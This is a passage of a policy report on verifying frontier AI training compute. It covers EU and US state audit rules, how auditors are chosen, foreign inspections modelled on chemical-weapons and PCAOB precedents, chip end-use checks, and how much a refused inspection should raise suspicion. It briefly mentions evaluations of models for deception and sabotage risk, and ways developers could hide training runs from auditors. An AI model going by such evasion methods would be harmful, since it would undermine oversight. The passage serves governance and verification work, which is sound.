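A company resisting an audit can't claim sovereignty against its own government's regulator, but it can dispute that the law covers its model, object that the regulator is asking for more than it needs, invoke trade secrets, or argue that the auditor is too close to a competitor. In some places the company also chooses and pays the auditor, an advantage that arms-control agreements don't give an inspected state.

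The European Union and the American states take nearly opposite approaches to choosing auditors. The European Commission, the EU's executive, picks its own experts and lets the company comment on them, while Illinois, the only state to require yearly audits, will let the developer pick. Both sets of rules also apply to companies based elsewhere that offer models to local users, so a large American developer will be subject to both.

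### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it imposes extra safety duties on developers of such models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue at the same time that its model is an exception. A developer that wants to avoid arguing for an exception has a reason to calculate a figure below the threshold.

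Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information, including technical documentation, which must list the computing resources used to train a model, such as the number of FLOP. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the documents leave doubts about compliance or if it wants to investigate a serious risk. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can also appoint independent experts and demand access through software interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, which gives the company specific terms it can contest.

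A developer that refuses access, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. Evaluators' access may extend to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The European Commission may also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators tested.

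A developer could argue that this goes beyond the Act, which names software interfaces and source code but not weights. The Commission could reply that the Act also allows "further appropriate technical means". In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed the draft's broad access powers as a clarification. The Commission probably has the better argument, but a developer told to hand over its weights, its most valuable file, would have good reason to test that argument in court.

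These powers suit model testing better than a compute audit. The regulation mentions the infrastructure that hosts a model, which may not be the cluster that trained it. The Commission would have to obtain training records under Article 91, which covers documents but does not let it inspect the chips.

### The company's say over experts and findings

The Commission can choose experts through an open call, keep a standing list and appoint from it without further competition, or choose members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months, but neither automatically disqualifies the expert. An engineer who left a rival 13 months ago might be appointed, although much of their knowledge of the rival's methods would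 still be current.

The company can't reject an expert. It may submit "reasoned observations" about an expert's independence or qualifications, and the Commission may end the appointment if these prove the problem "manifestly and unequivocally", a standard close to conclusive proof. (The clause cites the wrong paragraph for these observations.) Iran, by contrast, could exclude an IAEA inspector without proving anything. Nothing in the regulation suspends the evaluation while the Commission considers the complaint, so the expert could have read the code before the Commission ends the appointment.

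The company has stronger rights once the Commission reaches preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. It gets at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and it can ask to see the file. The company itself receives redacted versions of the documents cited against it. A few named lawyers and technical experts from outside the company can see nearly everything, provided they don't pass the contents on.

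That arrangement would be useful if the Commission doubted a developer's claim to have trained a model with unusually few operations and compared the claim with a rival's confidential records. The developer's outside experts could check the comparison without the developer learning how its rival trains models.

The Commission may keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. It normally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, but the regulation sets no period for keeping training logs. If a developer deletes its logs after a year, the Commission might have only summaries to check for the remaining four years.

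### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced models, which they define as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold (Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* compares the laws). Only California's is in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the accounting firm KPMG. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, but its audit requirement does not apply until 2028, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

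| Law | Position in December 2026 | Compulsory outside check | Who picks the auditor or expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | When the Commission decides to evaluate a model | The Commission |
| California | In force since January 2026 | None | – |
| New York | Starts in January 2027 | None | – |
| Illinois | Starts in January 2027, audits in 2028 | Yearly audit of large developers | The developer |

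WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes New York's law as requiring a single audit, but the law firm Cooley (2026) finds no audit requirement in it. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the confusion probably arose because the legislature first passed an audit requirement, which then disappeared during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

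The Illinois requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflict of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum first penalty would be 0.01 percent of revenue, compared with 3 percent under the EU's rules.

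WTOP News reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the law would force private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection is reasonable for safety plans, since two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a company has assessed a risk properly. It is much weaker for compute. Auditors may disagree about whether to count repeated operations, but once the law settles that, they only have to check a sum.

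Yet Illinois requires an audit of developers' safety plans but not of their FLOP totals. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on developers' safety frameworks. The developer calculates the FLOP total, which determines whether the law applies at all. If a developer calculated that its largest model fell just below 10²⁶ FLOP, no auditor would check the figure. This could easily matter, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold.

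Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law. They may have wanted outside scrutiny, but the law also required little that they could not control, since they will choose their own auditors.

Other states are working on rules for who may audit AI. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California legislators enacted two bills in 2026, one to develop standards for auditing organisations and one to create a state registry and ban unregistered firms from auditing AI. Virginia ordered a study of licensing. The Coalition is not a neutral observer, since it advised on or testified about several of these bills. A registry would at least give a regulator a list of auditors to choose from.

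### What evaluators have been given

Developers already voluntarily let some outsiders test their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked up to the end of 2025. The paper comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and many other organisations. Its authors include staff of METR and of Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, so it is partly the account of evaluators, some of whom would benefit if audits became compulsory. Its details are still credible, because they are specific and a developer could easily contradict them.

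Most evaluators had about the same access as a customer, which meant sending the model questions and studying the answers. A few got more, including METR, Apollo Research, the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. To the authors' knowledge, the extra access across all these pilots came to:

- versions of models without the usual refusals
- some of the model's written reasoning
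- a limited number of internal documents
- private assurances from the company on specific points
- one staff interview.

Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data, the model's internal workings or even basic documents about how the developer had trained it. They seldom got access to the model more than a few weeks before release, and some had only days. Developers sometimes changed the model during the test or would not promise to keep the test questions out of future training.

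When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, it saw an unredacted version and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. The same kind of access would help in a compute audit, because an auditor could confirm that a FLOP total is below a limit without publishing the total. Anthropic's 2026 invitation to METR suggests that access has improved since the paper, although Anthropic still decided what the public could read.

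Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, so they are poorly placed to tell a developer that it has broken a rule. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding may not get access to the developer's next model. Brundage and colleagues don't show that this has changed any particular report, and such pressure would be hard to prove.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the latest international promise, does not remove that dependence. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed it on 9 November 2026. The governments of the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

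Developers that signed the Call agreed to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they also promised to publish results that aren't sensitive in a shared public repository. But the commitment to outside testing applies only "where appropriate", and a developer can decide that a test is inappropriate or a result too sensitive. The declaration also isn't binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against its contents but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up.

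The evaluations it describes focus on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI systems. A company could keep all these promises without showing anyone how much compute it used.

### Testing a model does not reveal its training compute

Nearly all the evidence on evaluators' access concerns model testing, and access that is good enough for testing can be useless for a compute audit. Even possession of the weights would not settle the question. Take a model with 200 billion active weights. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token,

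*training compute = 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × number of tokens.*

If the developer trained the model on 8 trillion tokens, the total is 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. With 80 trillion tokens, it is 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both models would have the same number of weights. The second would probably perform better, but better data or methods could also explain the difference, so an auditor needs the training records.

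Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much more an auditor would need. The two lower levels can catch errors and carelessness, and the two higher ones are meant to catch deliberate deception too.

| Level | Evidence about compute | Could it reveal an undisclosed training run? | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's statements about training | No | $300,000 to $600,000 |
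| AAL-2 | Records of how the company allocated its compute; samples of training logs | No | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Full compute accounting and continuous monitoring | Yes, if it was large | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Yes, even if it was fairly small | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had achieved, and counted METR's review of the sabotage report among the first examples. They recommended AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment. Even if the leading companies reached AAL-2, an auditor could check the records of declared runs but would have to assume there were no others.

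A regulator could narrow that gap by requiring companies to report confidentially all the hardware in each data centre, as nuclear facilities report their material to the IAEA. Krawec (2026) suggests such reporting in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, but rates it as unlikely in the short term because no international body could compel it. A national government can already pass a law requiring the reports and punish false ones, and its police can get a search warrant if the reports don't match sales records.

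### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditing has many cautionary examples of auditors who depended on their clients. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An auditor in that position could lose both fees by refusing to approve the accounts.

Brundage and colleagues would therefore separate auditing from consulting and forbid lead auditors to hold shares in the company they audit. Other team members could keep their shares but would have to disclose them, because experts are scarce and many own stock in AI companies. People who recently left a developer could work on narrow technical questions but not lead the audit. The arrangement seems reasonable for model testing but more doubtful for training code, where the person answering a narrow technical question may also decide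 whether a run was legal.

Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from a single client would be hard to apply. In other industries, regulators start to worry when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor that earns the same fee from every client needs at least ten clients to keep each at 10 percent, or seven to keep each below 15. Few countries have that many leading AI developers, let alone enough for several competing auditors. Auditors could take on other kinds of work, or the limit could be higher, as the paper suggests.

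At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor. Insurers could pay, or a regulator could collect a levy from the whole industry. Cost shouldn't be an obstacle, since a $1 million audit would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered by the Illinois law. The paper does not recommend a payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

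A levy would solve only part of the problem, because who chooses the auditor matters at least as much as who pays the fee. If developers still chose among auditors paid from the levy, an auditor with a reputation for finding faults would get less work.

### Three ways to appoint an auditor

Suppose a developer has left a training run out of its training records, and five firms are qualified to audit them. The firms differ in how hard they look, and their chances of finding and reporting the missing run are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent. Everyone in the industry knows roughly which firm is which.

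| Method | Chance that the auditor reports the missing run |
|---|---|
| The developer picks the most lenient firm | 10% |
| The regulator picks the strictest firm | 90% |
| Random choice from all five | 50% |
| Random choice after the developer rejects one | 40% |
| Random choice after the developer rejects two | 30% |
| Random choice after developer and regulator each reject one | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a right to reject a few firms is tolerable and a right to reject many is not. If each side may reject one firm, the average is the same as with no rejections, and the firms at the two extremes cannot be chosen.

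Letting a company choose its own auditor invites leniency, because the auditor wants next year's contract. A rival or a foreign government has little reason to believe a favourable report by a firm the company selected, and publishing the auditor's name and terms of engagement would only partly help. However, the company can find a firm that understands its systems and trust it with secrets, and an honest company may learn more from an auditor it talks to freely.

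When the **regulator** chooses the auditor, the auditor can be biased towards suspicion or towards the findings the government wants. The table leaves out this drawback, and the strictest firm might also be the quickest to report a violation that never happened. Companies will object that the expert is hostile, unqualified or a former employee of a competitor, and the EU's rules let them be heard on this but give them very little power over the choice. The regulator should still choose when there is already evidence of a violation, because a suspected company should not help to pick its investigator.

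A **roster with limited rejections** fits routine audits of compute records best. The regulator would approve a list of firms in advance and draw one at random, and the company and the regulator could each reject one firm without giving reasons. Rejections for a proven conflict of interest would not count towards this limit. Companies would object that they might have to open their training code to a firm they distrust, and regulators would object that a weak firm might get a difficult case. Both objections are fair, but letting one side choose the auditor alone would be worse. Changing the firm every few years would also limit how close it became to the company.

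The main practical obstacle is that the list of auditors would be short. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of advanced AI, and most of them test models. If a roster had three firms and each side rejected one, only one would be left. A regulator could start by having ordinary accounting firms match chips with purchase records and reserving the specialists for the training logs. The EU's standing list and California's registry could both become such rosters if lawmakers added a random draw and a limited right of rejection.

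## Foreign inspectors at a company's site

A regulator and a company that disagree over a domestic audit can take the dispute to court. An inspection by a foreign inspector involves three parties. A treaty body or foreign government wants to enter, the host state has agreed or is still deciding, and the company that owns the secrets never signed the treaty.

### When the state and the company want different things

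The host state usually wants a clean report, and it may want its own inspectors admitted elsewhere in return. It pursues both by granting access that exposes the company's secrets. A training method that cuts the cost of a $1 billion run by a tenth is worth $100 million a run to the developer, but a diplomat may consider its disclosure a minor concession for an agreement.

If inspectors at a British chemical site can't get the records they need or enter a building, they may record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every other member state that Britain is breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention (the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). A company might accept that to keep a process secret, but the government would not.

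A company can also need a foreign inspection that its own government opposes. For years, Chinese companies listed in New York needed American inspectors to see their auditors' papers, but the Chinese government would not allow it.

The American and Chinese governments may regard their AI companies' methods as national assets and side with the companies against the inspectors. A government can then use a company's legal rights as an excuse to refuse access, claiming that it would open the site if its constitution allowed.

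### The American law on chemical inspections

Congress wrote the rules for OPCW inspections in the United States into a 1998 act, now part of *Title 22* of the U.S. Code. When the OPCW announces a routine inspection, the American government should send the site written notice, including the inspectors' names, within six hours. It must then ask for the company's consent, which the company may refuse "for any reason or no reason".

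If the company refuses, the government needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government shows, among other things, that the site is subject to such inspections and that the OPCW followed the agreed procedure in choosing it. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law. The judge normally hears only the government's side. Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal.

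An FBI agent accompanies nearly every team. The act bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining, presumably so that companies need not fear fines for unrelated violations. AI developers would probably want a similar ban on officials who enforce copyright or competition law, since training data would interest both.

Under *IAEA inspections*, a 2008 rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the operator of an American nuclear site also may not admit someone with IAEA credentials until the commission has confirmed the credentials. A data centre could easily copy this check to keep out impostors.

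The President decides whether to object to an inspector, and must give "great weight" to a reasonable belief that the person:

- has belonged to or taken part in a group involved in terrorism
- has committed an act that would be a felony under American law
- could, as a member of the team, endanger American national security or "economic well-being".

No court can review the decision. The President isn't limited to the three grounds either, because the act also protects objections made on any other basis.

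The risk to economic well-being would be the most important ground for rejecting inspectors in AI. Any software specialist could pass a valuable method to a competitor, so a President could legally reject nearly all of them. China could adopt the same wording. START's short list of grounds would be much safer for a compute agreement, at least for inspectors who only count chips.

The President may also refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection could threaten national security. The British government tells its companies that members of the convention can't refuse an OPCW inspection, so an American refusal could be legal under American law and still violate the convention.

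The act also bans sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories for analysis. A similar ban would hamper a compute inspectorate less than a chemical one, because compute inspectors could rerun segments of training on a trusted cluster inside the country and send only the result abroad. But a compute law would have to define "sample", because if the term covered a log's digital fingerprint, inspectors could not send the fingerprint to their headquarters abroad to be checked.

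The U.S. Code requires the President to report to Congress every year how many inspectors the United States has barred, any possible industrial espionage, and which companies claim to have lost trade secrets. This provision deserves to be copied unchanged for AI inspections, because the reports would show whether companies' fears were justified and whether the government was objecting to inspectors in order to obstruct inspections.

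### Why an American inspection may need a judge

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, including those of business premises. Richard Shiffrin, a Justice Department lawyer, explained how this would affect chemical inspections when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on an earlier version of the bill (*Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons*, 1996).

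If the company consents, the government doesn't need a warrant. If it refuses, the government can get an administrative warrant without evidence of wrongdoing, as long as it chose the site by reasonable and neutral standards. Shiffrin thought declared chemical plants clearly qualified because the industry was already heavily regulated and its owners knew that inspectors might come.

Undeclared sites were harder because most would probably fall outside that regulated industry. The government might then need a criminal warrant and might not have enough evidence to get one, in which case the inspection would not take place. Shiffrin argued that the United States would still be complying with the convention, which lets a host take account of its constitutional rules on searches. Congress went further than the bill he described and required a criminal warrant for any challenge inspection without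 consent, even at a declared plant.

American data centres have no comparable history of federal inspection. A law that required operators to register large clusters and gave them notice to expect inspectors would bring their legal position closer to that of chemical plants. If the inspectorate then chose sites at random from the register, a judge could probably approve routine visits without much difficulty.

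For a suspected secret cluster, however, high electricity use would be unlikely to persuade a judge, since many lawful businesses use a lot of power. If China had better evidence, possibly from its spies in the United States, it would have to give it to the US government to present in court. Beijing seems very unlikely to agree to that, especially within the MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline for opening a site.

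Only the American government's lawyers would normally speak at the hearing, and their government might not want the inspection. They could present a weak case, lose, and blame the Constitution. A compute agreement should therefore let the inspectorate give the judge its own written statement.

Obtaining consent in advance would be simpler. A developer could agree to inspections as a condition of its permit for large training runs. The chemical act provides for site-specific agreements with the OPCW but does not allow them to limit the owner's right to refuse inspection, so a compute law would have to leave out that restriction. A court might still question whether a company that needed the permit had consented freely.

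### The British approach

British companies can't refuse an OPCW inspection, and they can be prosecuted if they deny inspectors sufficient access or don't keep adequate records. In return, officials give them a lot of help.

A routine team usually has two to four inspectors, and the government usually sends three escorts, one of them a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. The escorts check the inspectors' equipment on arrival. Before the team leaves, the escorts make sure it has erased its computers' hard drives and takes no information away without the company's full consent. The company can ask for changes to sensitive passages in the draft report. Unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under Britain's chemical weapons law is a crime there, with a few exceptions.

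The UK government tells companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use would arouse suspicion. Site staff take any samples themselves. If nobody in Britain can analyse a sample, it may go, as a last resort, to a laboratory chosen by the OPCW. The American act would forbid this if the laboratory were abroad.

Britain receives about ten inspections a year and reports that most end without incident. Its system is quicker than the American one and seems better for routine visits. But the company has to rely on escorts whose employer wants a clean report, and they may press the company to show more than it needs to. This probably matters little at a chemical plant, where inspectors mainly compare quantities with records. An AI developer asked to open its training code would have more reason to want its own lawyer present.

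### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the American regulator that inspects accounting firms whose clients sell shares in the United States. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China obstructed it for over a decade. In 2009 China's securities regulator restricted American access to audit papers, citing national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

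The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Congress passed in 2020, bars a company's shares from trading on American markets if the PCAOB finds for two consecutive years that a government has prevented complete inspections of the company's auditor. The period was three years until Congress shortened it in December 2022. The PCAOB made its first such finding against China in 2021. *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*, a fact sheet from the SEC, the American securities regulator, put the number of companies at risk at roughly 200, with a combined value of $1 trillion to $2 trillion.

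On 26 August 2022 the two countries' regulators signed an agreement. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the PCAOB alone would select the firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors would see complete papers, keep what they needed and interview the auditors directly. The SEC added that nobody could redact the papers, although inspectors would view a limited set of restricted information under a special procedure.

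The PCAOB then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They inspected KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, starting with five audits and adding three as they learned more. They deliberately chose audits of the kinds China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. In December the PCAOB reported that it had received everything it asked for, and it withdrew its finding against China.

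This account comes from the PCAOB, which had good reason to announce a success. The three added audits are still fairly persuasive, because China could not have known about them when it signed. But eight audits are a small sample for some 200 companies, and the SEC chair said only that China had complied "at least in 2022", in a statement reproduced by the legal publisher CCH.

Some American politicians remained unconvinced. A letter published by Senator Rick Scott's office objected that the deal let Beijing control access and withhold some categories of information. The regulators had described the agreement but not published it, as the law firm Davis Polk noted, so outsiders could not check who was right. The parties to a compute agreement should at least publish its rules on access, which need not contain secrets.

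The dispute has not quite ended. In February 2026 the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the PCAOB's new members (Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). He said they would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). Inspectors still had access in October, four years after the agreement, when the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai on his first visit to China (China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). The American side repeated that it would not lower its standards and that cooperation depended on continued complete access (Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*, 2026).

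### Could the same pressure work for compute?

The PCAOB succeeded because Chinese companies wanted something the United States could take away. The penalty was also written into law, so China could not expect to avoid it by persuading one official, and the law set a clear test for complete access.

The United States has similar power over countries that buy its AI chips and can't make their own, because it could stop selling to any that refused inspections. A country that refused would keep the chips it already had, but if chips last about four years, it would soon need more to keep up.

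The threat would work less well against China. Chinese companies can buy domestic or smuggled chips, and the government may prefer that they buy domestic ones. Training code is also more sensitive than most audit papers, so China might rather lose the chips than show the code.

This pressure also does not help anyone inspect American data centres, because large American developers do not depend on Chinese stock markets for capital. The United States would accept inspectors only if it wanted access to Chinese sites in return or feared what would happen without an agreement.

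### Checking where exported chips went

The United States already inspects some foreign buyers of its technology. In an end-use check, Commerce Department officials, some of them stationed at embassies, visit a buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as promised. In China, they need the cooperation of the commerce ministry, which arranges the visits and sends its own officials along. A Chinese company that is willing to admit inspectors may still fail the check because the ministry never schedules the visit.

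Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's policy has been to penalise a company when a government prevents a check on it. If the check hasn't happened 60 days after the request for this reason, the department starts putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days it starts moving the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from most American goods. This is harsh on an honest buyer, but the department has no direct power over a foreign ministry.

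The policy seems to have worked where the government still had access to American technology that it could lose. In December 2022 the department took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List. Russia had already lost most of its access, so it had little reason to cooperate.

The 120 days would be far too long for a compute agreement. In that time, 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could perform about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about four times the level the MIRI draft prohibits. Even a prompt end-use check might not reveal a training run, because such checks mainly establish where chips are and who has them.

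In 2024 the department introduced a programme that let approved operators of data centres outside the United States receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, operators had to accept on-site reviews by American officials. An operator that agrees to inspections before the chips arrive has weaker grounds for objecting to them later.

### What Nvidia saw at Megaspeed

Sellers sometimes check their customers too, and Nvidia's experience shows that a refusal may reveal little. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a complicated supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken export rules.

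Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. Its shipments often sat in boxes for weeks or months before installation, and Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect them. Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating.

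Huang's account suggests that the closed boxes led to the ban, but the government may have influenced it as much. According to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. The ban came a month later.

A customer that can choose even a few boxes to keep closed can defeat the check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 boxes are empty. Inspectors who open 30 at random have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one empty box. But if the customer may withhold 100 boxes and chooses the empty ones, the inspectors can open all the others and find nothing wrong. For this reason, the PCAOB was right to insist on choosing which audits to inspect.

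Nvidia was also a poor choice of inspector, because it was checking a company that bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips. Huang also had a personal conflict of interest. He acknowledged an affair with a woman who had been a senior Megaspeed executive, though he says he gave her no sensitive information. An independent inspectorate would have had to keep anyone with such a tie off the case.

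Nvidia now requires customers to use software that tracks its chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), but Huang conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Congress is considering two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, that would add controls on chip exports.

### A dispute at a cloud provider

A cloud provider rents its computers to others, so an inspection can expose secrets that belong to its customers rather than to the provider or the state. In the earlier example, a site had 10,000 H100s, and its one declared training run left 3.7 million chip-hours unexplained. Suppose an American company owns that site, the site is in Virginia, and the United States has joined a compute agreement and implemented it with a law copied from its chemical weapons law.

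The provider says it rented 3.55 million of those chip-hours to an AI developer, which used them to serve its own customers. A hospital group used 100,000 and a defence contractor 50,000. An international team wants to check this, and one of its software specialists used to work for a Chinese developer.

| Who objects | Ground | Clause of the copied law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Customers will leave if foreigners can read their data | Consent or a warrant | Inspectors enter if a judge agrees |
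| AI developer | Its code is a trade secret | No inspection of research data unless the treaty requires it | Depends on the treaty's wording |
| Hospital group | Patients' privacy | Site agreement listing data that inspectors may not see | Records stay closed |
| Defence contractor | Classified work | President's power to refuse an inspection | The whole site could stay closed |
| US government | The specialist's former employer | President's power to object to an inspector | A substitute is needed |
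| Inspectorate | It wants to analyse the logs at its headquarters | No analysis of samples abroad | Analysis takes place in the United States |

Some arithmetic can take the hospital group and the contractor out of the dispute. Even at 90 percent utilisation with 8-bit numbers, their 150,000 chip-hours together would amount to only

150,000 × 3,600 seconds × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.9 ≈ 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

If the agreement covers only runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors do not need to read either customer's data. They should concentrate on the developer's share, which could have supported a run of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

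This works only if the provider has divided the chip-hours correctly. It could have attributed some of the developer's work to the hospital, and the obvious way to check is to compare its invoices with the hospital's. But the American act excludes financial, sales, pricing and research data from inspections unless the treaty requires them (U.S. Code). Those exclusions are reasonable for a chemical plant, but here they would keep the most useful evidence from inspectors. The compute agreement should therefore expressly require access to job logs, invoices for computing time and, where these leave doubts, the code.

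The developer has the most to lose and the weakest legal position. Under the American act, the right to refuse consent belongs to the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge of the premises. A developer that rents a whole hall might argue that it is an occupant, but one that rents time on shared machines probably can't. The judge would not normally hear from the developer either. The provider might welcome the inspection, because handing over the developer's logs could clear the provider of suspicion.

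A compute law should give such a customer notice and a chance to ask for protective measures, such as letting inspectors read its code only on site. It should not give every customer a veto, because a provider with thousands of customers could find one willing to object.

The government's objection may be fair if the specialist recently left the Chinese developer. A substitute could read the code while the specialist checked the network cables, so the dispute need not delay the inspection.

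The contractor's objection is also reasonable, but using the President's power to refuse the inspection would be a crude answer, because it would protect the developer too. Separating the contractor's work beforehand would be better. Its 50,000 chip-hours amount to about 70 chips running for a month, which would fit in nine eight-chip servers. The provider could put these servers in a separate locked room, and inspectors could count them and seal the network cables without learning what the contractor was computing.

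## Responding when an inspector or a site is refused

Every objection in the Virginia example had a workable answer, but sometimes an inspected party rejects every answer offered. The inspectorate must then decide how suspicious to be and what it can do in response.

### How much suspicion a refusal justifies

Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance that a site is breaking the agreement. Suppose also that compliant parties refuse entry 20 percent of the time and violators refuse 60 percent of the time, with the remaining violators letting inspectors in and relying on hiding the evidence. Out of 1,000 such sites, 100 would be in violation, and 60 of those would refuse. Of the other 900, 180 would also refuse. Violators would account for 60 of the 240 refusals, or 25 percent.

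Bayes' rule gives the same result for any rate of honest refusal, *h*:

*chance of a violation after a refusal = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × h)*

| How often compliant parties refuse | Chance of a violation after a refusal | Chance of a violation after entry is granted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 4% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 12% | 8% |

If half of all compliant parties refuse, inspectors learn almost nothing from a refusal, and their estimate of the chance that the party is in violation rises only from 10 to 12 percent. Negotiators can't do much about how often violators refuse, but they can make refusals by compliant parties rare by offering substitute inspectors and protecting secrets well. Cutting the share of compliant parties that refuse from 20 to 5 percent would more than double the chance that a refusing party is in violation.

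These estimates are weak in practice because nobody has measured either refusal rate for compute inspections. Even in arms control, outsiders seldom learn whether a government that refused was cheating, and they learned this about Syria only because its government fell.

The starting estimate of the probability of cheating matters just as much. If an honest state would refuse 5 percent of the time, a refusal would raise one analyst's estimate from 1 percent to 11 percent and another's from 30 percent to 84 percent. American and Chinese officials who agreed on everything else could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same refusal.

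Repeated refusals are also easy to overcount. A second independent refusal would raise the 57 percent to 94 percent, but a second refusal for the same reason as the first, such as a ban on one nationality, would add almost nothing.

Once refusing looks incriminating, violators will refuse less often and hide things better. Suppose 10 percent of parties are violators. If violators refused 10 percent of the time and compliant parties 5 percent, a refusal would imply an 18 percent chance of a violation. Fewer refusals by violators would still be progress, since inspectors would get into more of their sites.

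### From a substitute to sanctions

An inspectorate would normally try the mildest response first, although it should secure the logs immediately whatever else it does.

| Response | What it needs | How a party or its allies can block it |
|---|---|---|
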